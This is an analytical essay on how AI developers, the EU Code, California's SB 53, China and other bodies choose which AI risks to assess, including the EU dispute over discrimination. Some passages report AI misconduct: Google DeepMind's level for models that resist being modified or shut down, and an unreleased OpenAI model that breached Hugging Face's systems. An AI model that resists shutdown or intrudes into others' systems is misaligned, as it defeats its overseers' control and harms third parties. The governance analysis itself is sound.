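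In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked risks to its research categories. It argued that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information, and that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. A very severe risk can therefore be left off the tracked list because it is hard to measure.

Because OpenAI tracks cyberattack as a risk, it must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, points out that cyber is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Leaving cyber off the list would therefore have weakened OpenAI's protection against its own models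 as well as against hackers.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk, but Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (April 2025) that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

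Besides citing the criteria, OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. It said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and to investigate influence operations that use its products. But it did not make persuasion a research category, even though research categories are for risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

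Experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than weapons or cyberattacks.

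Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The level applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company said the level built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It had also developed new evaluations, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

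OpenAI and Google DeepMind could classify the same risk differently. Suppose a campaign uses a model to persuade three million people to refuse a vaccine over a year, and 2,500 of them die as a result. The deaths reach OpenAI's threshold for severity, but OpenAI could still decide not to track the risk because the harm builds slowly and health authorities have time to respond. Google DeepMind's definition does not require harm to be immediate. If Google DeepMind treats public health as a high-stakes context, a model capable of running this campaign could reach the company's critical level.

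The EU Code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which published the change two months after the Code made manipulation a compulsory risk. The announcement also describes models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, which closely follows the Code's definition of loss of control. Flynn and her colleagues do not give the Code as a reason for the change, but Google's list now has an entry for each of the Code's four compulsory risks.

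### OpenAI's second list

The Code required OpenAI, as a signatory, to assess manipulation even though the company's own policy had dropped that risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included practices that go beyond the law.

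OpenAI's governance framework lists cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, mostly in the Code's words, and fits California's definition into the same headings. For example, loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The cyber offence entry also covers help for human attackers, which California's definition probably leaves out, so OpenAI can use one definition for both the Code and California.

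The entry on manipulation is much less developed than those on the other three domains. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of those domains but none for manipulation. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than evaluating models before release.

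This argument has some merit. A propaganda operation might ask a model for 800 short posts that each look harmless, and looking for patterns of coordinated accounts would reveal more than testing any single post. But monitoring can only find a campaign once it has started and, unlike a controlled experiment with volunteers, it can't measure how much more persuasive a new model is than its predecessor.

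The science is also mature enough for at least provisional tiers for manipulation. OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control, although it says those are also exploratory, apart from the ones on self-improvement. A first tier for manipulation might cover a model that is about as persuasive as a typical human campaigner, and a second might cover one that reliably outperforms professionals over several conversations. OpenAI could revise both as the evidence improves.

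The Code requires risk tiers and, normally, model evaluations for each of the four risks. What OpenAI has published on manipulation appears to fall short of this. This may not be a breach, because the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the office can now demand the underlying documents or run its own tests.

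OpenAI's definition of manipulation is also somewhat narrower than the Code's. It mentions distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that misleads one finance minister over several weeks fits the Code's definition, which includes high-stakes decision-makers, but fits OpenAI's less clearly. OpenAI says its definition includes these examples, so the AI Office could argue that it still covers the minister's case.

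OpenAI has also put nuclear and radiological weapons back on the list, because both the Code and California's law cover them. As with manipulation, it doesn't say how it will measure these risks. The CBRN tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its 2025 argument that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

### How companies define their duties under SB 53

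OpenAI's governance framework adapts California's thresholds. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. Unlike California, OpenAI doesn't count serious injuries toward the 50. But the word "including" leaves room for other severe harms, and the statute applies however OpenAI words its policy.

Anthropic's SB 53 framework, published in December 2025, lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, which is fairly close to California's definition. Google uses one framework for both its voluntary and legal commitments. GovAI's reviewer tentatively prefers this approach and does not think the other two companies needed a separate document.

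OpenAI's use of two documents affects which of its promises California can enforce. OpenAI copied the description of a "Critical" cyber capability from its Preparedness Framework into its legal framework, as the third tier, but left out the instruction to halt further development until adequate safeguards exist. The legal framework instead commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that the stricter promise to halt development belongs to a voluntary policy that California can't enforce.

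xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, but that still obliges it to assess manipulation, which is not a domain in its own framework. Meta signed none of the Code. The AI Office could ask Meta why it had left out manipulation, but could not simply tell it to follow the Code's list.

### The case for developer choice and the case against it

Developers are the first to learn what their models can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Legislators could hardly have written a rule for Astra in time, because they would not have known what it could do.

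Companies can also revise their lists faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months, and it logs its changes publicly. In 2025, OpenAI separated self-improvement from its broader category of "model autonomy", partly because the two needed different tests. A regulator would probably have had to hold a consultation to make such a technical correction.

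But a company that can revise its list quickly may not do so. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a "Critical" level. Sixteen months later, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level, and the 2025 edition was still in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document, after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

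OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and allowed other work on Astra to continue under tighter controls. Whether this satisfied its rule to halt further development is debatable, because the evidence was preliminary and the company was still strengthening its safeguards. The breach also involved dangers that resemble two of OpenAI's research categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI's staff had identified those dangers more than a year earlier but had not considered the threat models mature enough to track.

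OpenAI's practice then went beyond its published rules. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development and said the company had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These precautions are stronger than many laws require, but outsiders can't easily tell which of them OpenAI has committed to keeping.

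The more serious objection is that companies may choose which risks to list out of self-interest. A company that adds a domain has to pay for the tests and may have to delay a product if the results are bad. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance laboratory at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. The timing of the persuasion decision makes it reasonable to suspect self-interest, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. In the same revision, OpenAI also removed nuclear weapons from its tracked categories, which it had little commercial reason to do.

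Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers often present value judgements as technical decisions. For example, experts can estimate how many people a propaganda campaign might kill, but OpenAI made a value judgement when it set its criteria to require thousands of deaths rather than hundreds. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgements, and require companies to explain their choices at each, while leaving the choices to them.

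When OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk list, it recorded the decision in a change log and gave reasons, which allowed critics to object within a day. It has also promised to publish material changes to its legal framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can more easily hide a change in how much testing it does if the list stays the same. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

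A developer can also change its staffing without revising its list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many people still work on each domain and what tests they have run, and a published list of risks doesn't include that information.

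## How far the lists differ

OpenAI put manipulation back on a list of risks because it had signed the EU Code, although California's law would have let the company leave it out. The table below shows how the Code, the California law and seven other lists or groups of lists compare on twelve domains. All are described as they stand in late 2026.

### Twelve domains on nine lists

The coding rule is as follows:

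- **M (mandatory):** the document obliges a developer to assess the domain, whether by law, by a code it has signed or by its own published commitment.
- **N (named):** the document mentions the domain as an example, a research priority or a voluntary item.
- **– (absent):** the document doesn't mention it.
- **? (unclear):** the wording could be read either way.

| Domain | EU Code | US state laws | UK and US institutes | China | NIST | International report | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
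|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | M | M | N | N | N | N | M | M | M |
| Radiological and nuclear | M | M | – | N | N | – | M | M | M |
| Cyber | M | M | N | N | N | N | M | M | M |
| Loss of control | M | M | N | N | – | N | M | M | M |
| Automated AI research | N | – | ? | – | – | – | M | M | M |
| Manipulation | M | – | N | ? | ? | N | M | M | – |
| Discrimination | N | – | – | M | N | – | – | – | – |
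| Privacy | N | – | – | M | N | – | – | – | – |
| Illegal content | N | – | N | M | N | N | – | – | – |
| Labour | ? | – | N | N | – | N | – | – | – |
| Environment | N | – | – | N | N | – | – | – | – |
| Concentration of power | N | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some columns combine documents. The institutes' column follows the UK research agenda and the ministerial announcements, which are more detailed than the US centre's national security mandate. For China, M marks the risks a provider must test for before filing a service, and N marks those found only in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The developers' columns combine each company's voluntary framework with any separate one it wrote for SB 53.

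Four cells are unclear. The Code mentions economic security but not jobs. The UK institute studies "autonomous systems", which could include systems that do AI research. NIST and the Chinese documents cover false information and emotional dependence on chatbots, which only some definitions of manipulation include.

All nine columns include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack, and all except NIST's include loss of control. The agreement is weaker for China, whose entries for these three risks all come from guidance. None of the three is among the 31 risks that providers test for.

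The lists differ more in the domains they make mandatory (marked M). Only China requires assessment of discrimination, privacy and illegal content. It does not require assessment of any domain that is mandatory in the EU or the US states, unless its entry on false information counts as manipulation.

The law may still address a harm marked with an N or a dash. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that other parts of the AI Act require documented risk management for systems used in hiring or credit, and that EU data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. Those duties apply to particular uses, so they don't require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for bias or leaks before release.

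Automated AI research is mainly a developers' concern. All three companies commit to assessing it, while the Code mentions it only as a possible cause of loss of control. Concentration of power appears only in the Code's appendix of examples. Anthropic's column has a dash for manipulation, but the company must still assess that risk because it signed the Code.

These three companies aren't typical of the industry. In December 2025, METR quoted the published safety policies of twelve companies side by side and listed the threats each one covers. Eleven of the twelve covered biological weapons, and ten covered cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA covered discrimination. None listed privacy, jobs, the environment or concentration of power. The comparison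 is now somewhat out of date, since OpenAI has added manipulation and Anthropic has rewritten its policy.

### Where the same word means different things

Every list in the table includes cyber risk, but the entries describe different dangers. California's definition probably covers only attacks that a model carries out unsupervised, whereas the Code also covers help for human attackers. NIST's entry includes attacks on AI systems, such as model theft. Two developers using different definitions could both report that they had "assessed cyber risk", but their reports would not be comparable.

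The Code's definition of loss of control includes temporary loss, but the International AI Safety Report's does not. California counts loss of control only on a catastrophic scale.

Companies set different thresholds even for biological weapons, the least disputed domain. The policies that METR quotes use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft gives its lowest rating to a model that repeats what is already public. The companies also group attackers differently. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives meaningful help to anyone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Microsoft has a similar level for people with a scientific education, but it rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the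 barriers for someone with little skill. The same experiment with volunteers could therefore put a model in OpenAI's second-highest category and Microsoft's highest.

In the Chinese standard, discrimination means discriminatory content in an answer. A test for it would catch an ethnic slur but miss a speech system that misunderstands one region's dialect twice as often as another's. NIST's entry covers that kind of failure. The meaning of "illegal content" differs most. The Code's examples include child sexual abuse material, while the Chinese list starts with inciting subversion of state power.

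### What the coding studies found

The table covers the best-known lists. Two larger studies coded hundreds of documents or provisions, and both found that naming a risk is much more common than doing something specific about it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that write rules for advanced models but host no company that trains them at the frontier. They include the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers also recorded when a full search found nothing,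 which most inventories don't do.

The provisions on risk assessment mention these domains most often, and one provision can count under several:

- cross-cutting risks, 29 provisions;
- fundamental rights, 21;
- cyber, 21;
- democracy and manipulation, 15;
- loss of control, 11;
- CBRN, 11;
- concentration of power, 5.

This order differs considerably from that of the developers' lists. Fundamental rights appear almost twice as often as weapons, partly because many governments borrowed the language of data protection law. South Korea has binding assessment duties that apply to developers, but its law names critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability rather than any catastrophic domain.

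Most of the provisions on CBRN weapons and loss of control that apply before a model's release also come from the EU. Six of the 11 CBRN provisions apply before release. Five of those are in EU documents, and the sixth is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. All five loss-of-control provisions that apply before release are from the EU.

Only 22% of the 382 provisions are in binding law, and half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments have converged on the form of regulation but not on its legal force. They also found four versions of the same concern about control, no two of which share a threshold. Under ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about kill switches and limits on self-replication, and India calls for human approval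 of critical actions. Under the EU Code, a company is not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

The counts depend partly on how they were made. The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They generally made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can outweigh a short statute. They also left out defence and national security, which would include some work on weapons.

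The other study covers the US federal government, which the middle-power sample leaves out. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents, including bills that never passed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on each of the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, giving 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 for a description of specific measures, usually at least a paragraph long.

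| MIT subdomain | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| Privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (43%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
| AI goals that conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 (5%) |
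| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 (19%) |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 (5%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |

For every risk subdomain, at most half of the documents that mentioned it included specific measures. Federal documents addressed discrimination in specific terms as often as weapons, although the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk omits discrimination. A document can also name a risk without reaching the people most exposed to it. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance.

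The scores depend on the accuracy of the language model that assigned them. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers in the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the method tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance language. Its *AI Governance Map* says the model handles the concept of "governance failure" too poorly for that category's high ranking to be reliable, so Hung and colleagues' count of 267 documents in the category is best set aside. The large gaps, such as 332 documents against nine, are more convincing than the small ones.

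A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, reaches a similar conclusion with a harsher scale. It scores 21 laws, policies and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The scores are weak evidence because one person assigned them, but they take enforcement into account, which the federal study didn't measure.

### One model in the EU, California and China

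Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations. The company has signed the EU Code and wants to offer the model as a public chatbot in Paris, Los Angeles and Shanghai.

In the EU, the company must fully assess the risks of CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, and search for other systemic risks. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If each of the four assessments took that long, one team doing them in turn would need 16 weeks, although a large developer would run them in parallel. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the company must also confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of doing so.

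California's law requires few new tests from a company that has already done the EU assessments. The EU work on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control covers most of what California's definition requires. The company must check separately whether the model, acting unsupervised, could commit assault, extortion or theft on a catastrophic scale. It must then sort its EU risk scenarios by amount of harm, because only California's law sets a minimum. Most of the remaining work is publishing its framework and summaries of its assessments.

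China requires a separate assessment. Irigoyen and colleagues note that providers must carry out a security evaluation and file the algorithm for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, which a public chatbot very probably can. The company would prepare at least 3,000 questions, check at least 2,600 answers against the standard, and sample its training data. Its EU results on nerve agents or network intrusion would hardly help. If its open search in the EU had produced tests for discrimination or privacy, it could reuse some of the questions, but it would have to regrade the answers under Chinese rules.

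The company might also need a different version of the chatbot for China, because a filter that blocked accurate but politically sensitive answers would make the service worse in Paris.

If the model were smaller, at 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would still presume systemic risk, but California's law on frontier models would no longer apply. China's duty would be the same, since it doesn't depend on computing power. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, like California's, but Schwab and colleagues point out that a model there must also meet tests of technical advancement and severity.

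### Converging or drifting apart

Those who see convergence expect companies to build one testing programme for the strictest market. Iradukunda (2025), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes the global baseline for its signatories. The example supports this for the EU and California, where one set of tests meets most of the requirements in both places. Recent changes to company policies also support it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have entries for all four of the Code's compulsory risks. The US states have converged even more closely, with Illinois copying California's definition almost word for word.

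Christoph (2026), also summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects less because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. It can then give Europeans a full risk assessment and other customers the legal minimum. This is a good argument about disclosure, but it doesn't apply to tests the company has already run. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

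The middle rows of the table give better evidence of drift. The UK institute's founding remit and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report both named discrimination and privacy, but their current lists include neither domain. Without those changes, each domain would appear in five columns instead of three. China's 2025 standard dropped the 2024 paragraph on weapons and self-copying AI, which moved China away from the Western lists in that respect, even as Chinese guidance on extreme risks became more detailed.

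Gomez and colleagues (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues cite, find differences even between the two texts that overlap most in the example. SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. A company might therefore have to report an accident in one place but not the other, even if it had used the same test to look for the danger beforehand.

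On balance, the Western lists are converging on a few domains of catastrophic risk and diverging on discrimination and privacy. China's guidance has moved closer to the Western lists, but its compulsory tests have not. Even where lists name the same risks, they do not yet share methods for assessing them. For example, Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two of their 101 documents: the EU Code and the UK institute's 2024 account of its approach.

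## The dispute over discrimination and fundamental rights in the EU Code

Large-scale discrimination was on the list of mandatory risks in the first two drafts of the EU Code. The drafters took it off in March 2025, and politicians who had negotiated the AI Act accused them of narrowing the law. The dispute is about what a few words in the Act's definition of systemic risk mean, and the final text of July 2025 did not settle it.

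### The list in four versions

| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks | What signatories do with the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Unlisted risks, for example to public health | The draft calls its list non-exhaustive |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Infrastructure failures; privacy; child sexual abuse material; intimate images made without consent; other large-scale harms | They "commit to considering" them |
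| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Risks to health, safety and security; to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; to society | The draft lists them "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Five broad types, with discrimination as an example | They compile candidates and decide which are systemic |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six risks in the November 2024 draft. Signatories had to base their risk assessment on these, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* describes the last risk as covering discrimination against "individuals, communities or societies", a phrase that also appears in the Act's recital 110. The drafters then expected the list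 to grow, and a survey on the draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked which risks they should add first.

In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) moved automated AI research from its own entry into loss of human oversight, but assessing it remained mandatory. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* explains the first draft's concern that AI could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The final entry on loss of control still includes this concern. A company must therefore assess automated research as a way of losing control, but it has less reason to ask whether faster research would give criminals better tools before anyone can prepare.

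The second draft also narrowed the entry on discrimination to illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. The entry excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression. One example was a model that passes a discriminatory pattern on to many products built on it.

Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed discrimination from the mandatory list. The draft still mentioned it in two places, as an example of a risk to fundamental rights and as "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies that can cause other risks. The final appendices mention it in the same two places.

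Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft required companies to set risk tiers only for the mandatory risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so if a company left out discrimination, nobody had to check whether it was right to do so.

According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, companies had to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess one fully only if they found it specific to high-impact capabilities. Critics who called the assessment "optional" or "voluntary" therefore overstated slightly, but they had some reason for their wording, since the drafters themselves wrote of risks that providers "may choose to assess".

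### The reasons for the shorter list

The third draft gives two reasons for the cut. The drafters wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed" through the Act's own rules on AI systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The drafting chairs also wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building the Code on a kind of safety framework that many companies already had, according to an explanation quoted in CDT's joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories, who include the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, reply that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, so a Code built on them would have the same gap.

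It is hard to tell how much of the change companies asked for, because the AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, complains in *GPAI Code of Practice* that several closed workshops with model providers replaced the AI Office's last open consultations. Companies had an obvious interest in a shorter list. Hacker and colleagues note that a broader idea of systemic risk would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

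The drafters' first reason is hard to reconcile with their own earlier work. The second draft lists the considerations they used to choose its five mandatory risks, starting with "specific to high-impact capabilities". They kept discrimination on the list when they applied this test in December, but removed it when they applied the test again in March, although the Act had not changed.

The drafters' note on the cut doesn't mention immature tests for discrimination, which could be another defence of the shorter list. The December draft counts against that defence. The drafters considered whether methods for assessing a risk existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether earlier work had shown that at least parts of the risk could be assessed, and they kept discrimination on the list. Manipulation has been mandatory in every version, although tests for it are much less developed.

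### What the Act's negotiators objected to

In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) protested to the Commission's vice-president for technology in late March 2025 that making the treatment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement they had reached. Seven of the eight signatories were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the member states.

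Benifei and colleagues argue that capability is legally relevant only to whether a model falls under the heavier duties, not to which risks its provider must assess. Once a model is in scope, they say, its provider must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

Article 3(65) doesn't quite say this, though it would be a sensible way to write the law. The article defines a systemic *risk*, not only a type of model, as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The letter quotes the definition's mention of fundamental rights but omits the requirement of specificity. Harm to fundamental rights is one way a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market, so it helps a risk meet one of the definition's three tests, but the risk must still meet the other two.

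The negotiators have a stronger argument from Article 51. It lets the Commission place a model under the heavier duties because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and the number of users is one of the criteria. If the Commission did this to a popular model of moderate ability, and every systemic risk had to come from frontier capabilities, the provider might have nothing to assess. Lazaro Cabrera and her colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1 as an example in 2025. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the computing threshold, but red-teaming had found harmful bias in it. Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 more narrowly and think a model can't qualify without high-impact capabilities, so this argument doesn't settle the dispute either.

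Recital 110 supports the critics more directly, because it lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say the Act's drafters took the recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Caroli worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, so she was in a good position to know. But a recital can only help to interpret the word "specific" in the article, not remove it.

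CDT found another inconsistency, this time between the March draft and the Act. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a company might have had to report that its model had caused widespread discrimination, even though it was not required to test the model for that risk.

The critics also argued that the draft departed from an international consensus, citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covered bias and privacy. That argument has become weaker because the 2026 edition dropped both subjects and the UK government has told its testing institute not to work on bias.

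### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT went through the laws on the drafters' list and found gaps in each.

| Law | Why it may miss discrimination by a model |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on AI systems | Many products built on a model are not high-risk. Where the rules do apply, they cover risks that the product's maker can reasonably reduce through design or technical information |
| Data protection law | It mainly concerns personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
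| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks to rights covers only very large platforms and search engines |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to rights |

A small company might build recruitment software on another firm's model. Recruitment software is normally high-risk under the Act, so the company must look for bias. If it finds that the model marks down applicants who write in a certain dialect, it can add a filter or change its instructions to the model, but it probably can't retrain the model. Other companies that use the same model may each find the same fault, or miss it. The March draft didn't require the model's provider to tell these companies what it had done to detect bias in its training data.

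The drafters still had a reasonable point. Whether a shortlist of applicants is discriminatory depends on the job and on who applied, and the employer knows far more about both than the model's provider does. A provider can test for general tendencies, such as lower scores for one dialect, but can't assess every use. This is a good reason to require assessments from both providers and the organisations that use their models, but it doesn't justify leaving providers out.

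Article 3(65) also has no exemption for risks that another law covers. Cyberattacks and chemical weapons are already illegal, and both are on the mandatory list. When legislators wanted an overlap with another law to relieve a company of its duties, they said so, as they did for large platforms covered by the Digital Services Act.

### Harms that weaker models also cause

Both sides accept that advanced models can discriminate, but they disagree about whether "specific to high-impact capabilities" excludes a harm that weaker models also cause. CDT argues that it shouldn't, because an advanced model that thousands of products rely on can multiply an old harm. Under the March text's interpretation, the danger had to come from what the most advanced models can do.

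A strict version of the drafters' view would also rule out risks on the third draft's mandatory list, such as large-scale fraud, which older chatbots can help with too. That leaves the comparative reading, under which a risk counts when the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept this reading.

Under a comparative test, the dispute over discrimination depends on evidence, which is mixed. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who use it. Hacker and colleagues cite work in which implicit bias increased with model size in the Llama and GPT families, and other work in which further training reduced explicit bias in larger models. Most of these studies tested models that are now several generations old.

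Hacker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. Wide use alone is a weak basis, because reach doesn't make a risk specific. The argument is stronger when the wider use depends on a new ability. Suppose an old model could only sort CVs, and a new one, equally biased against one dialect, can also interview applicants and recommend whom to hire. If employers use the new model only to sort more CVs, the extra harm comes from reach, but if they let it run interviews that people used to run, the extra harm comes from a capability the old model lacked.

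Intimate images made without consent are harder to fit into the definition. Hacker and colleagues note that image models well behind the frontier already produce them. A company could admit that its new model makes such images but argue that it adds little to what people can already do with older software. The drafters could answer that duties on a few frontier companies would not stop people from using those older tools. But Hacker and colleagues also describe how Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced such images at scale on the social network X. A test that compares models with one another can miss the effect of making an existing ability available to a very large number of people.

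The comparative reading fits the Act best. Contrary to what the negotiators believed, it doesn't require discrimination to be on the mandatory list, because a new model might be no more biased than its predecessors. But it doesn't justify ruling discrimination out in advance either. A company can't know that its new model is no worse until it has measured the bias, so it should have to run at least a basic test before it rejects the risk.

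### The final text and enforcement

The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. It ended the division into "selected" and "other" risks, which ALLAI welcomed, and gave companies a clearer duty to consider discrimination when they list candidate risks. ALLAI also said the text no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary, but that is too generous, because candidate risks must still pass a specificity test that does not apply to the four named risks. Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise that leaves a "fundamental rights gap". WITNESS, a human rights organisation, complains in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that private-sector interests came before requests for stronger protection.

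It is unclear whether the dispute has reopened since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It had not ended by that June, when Hacker and colleagues were still calling at a conference for a change to the Act's definition. The AI Office could raise the question itself by asking a signatory why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. If the Commission then fined the company and the company appealed, the EU courts would have to decide what "specific" means.

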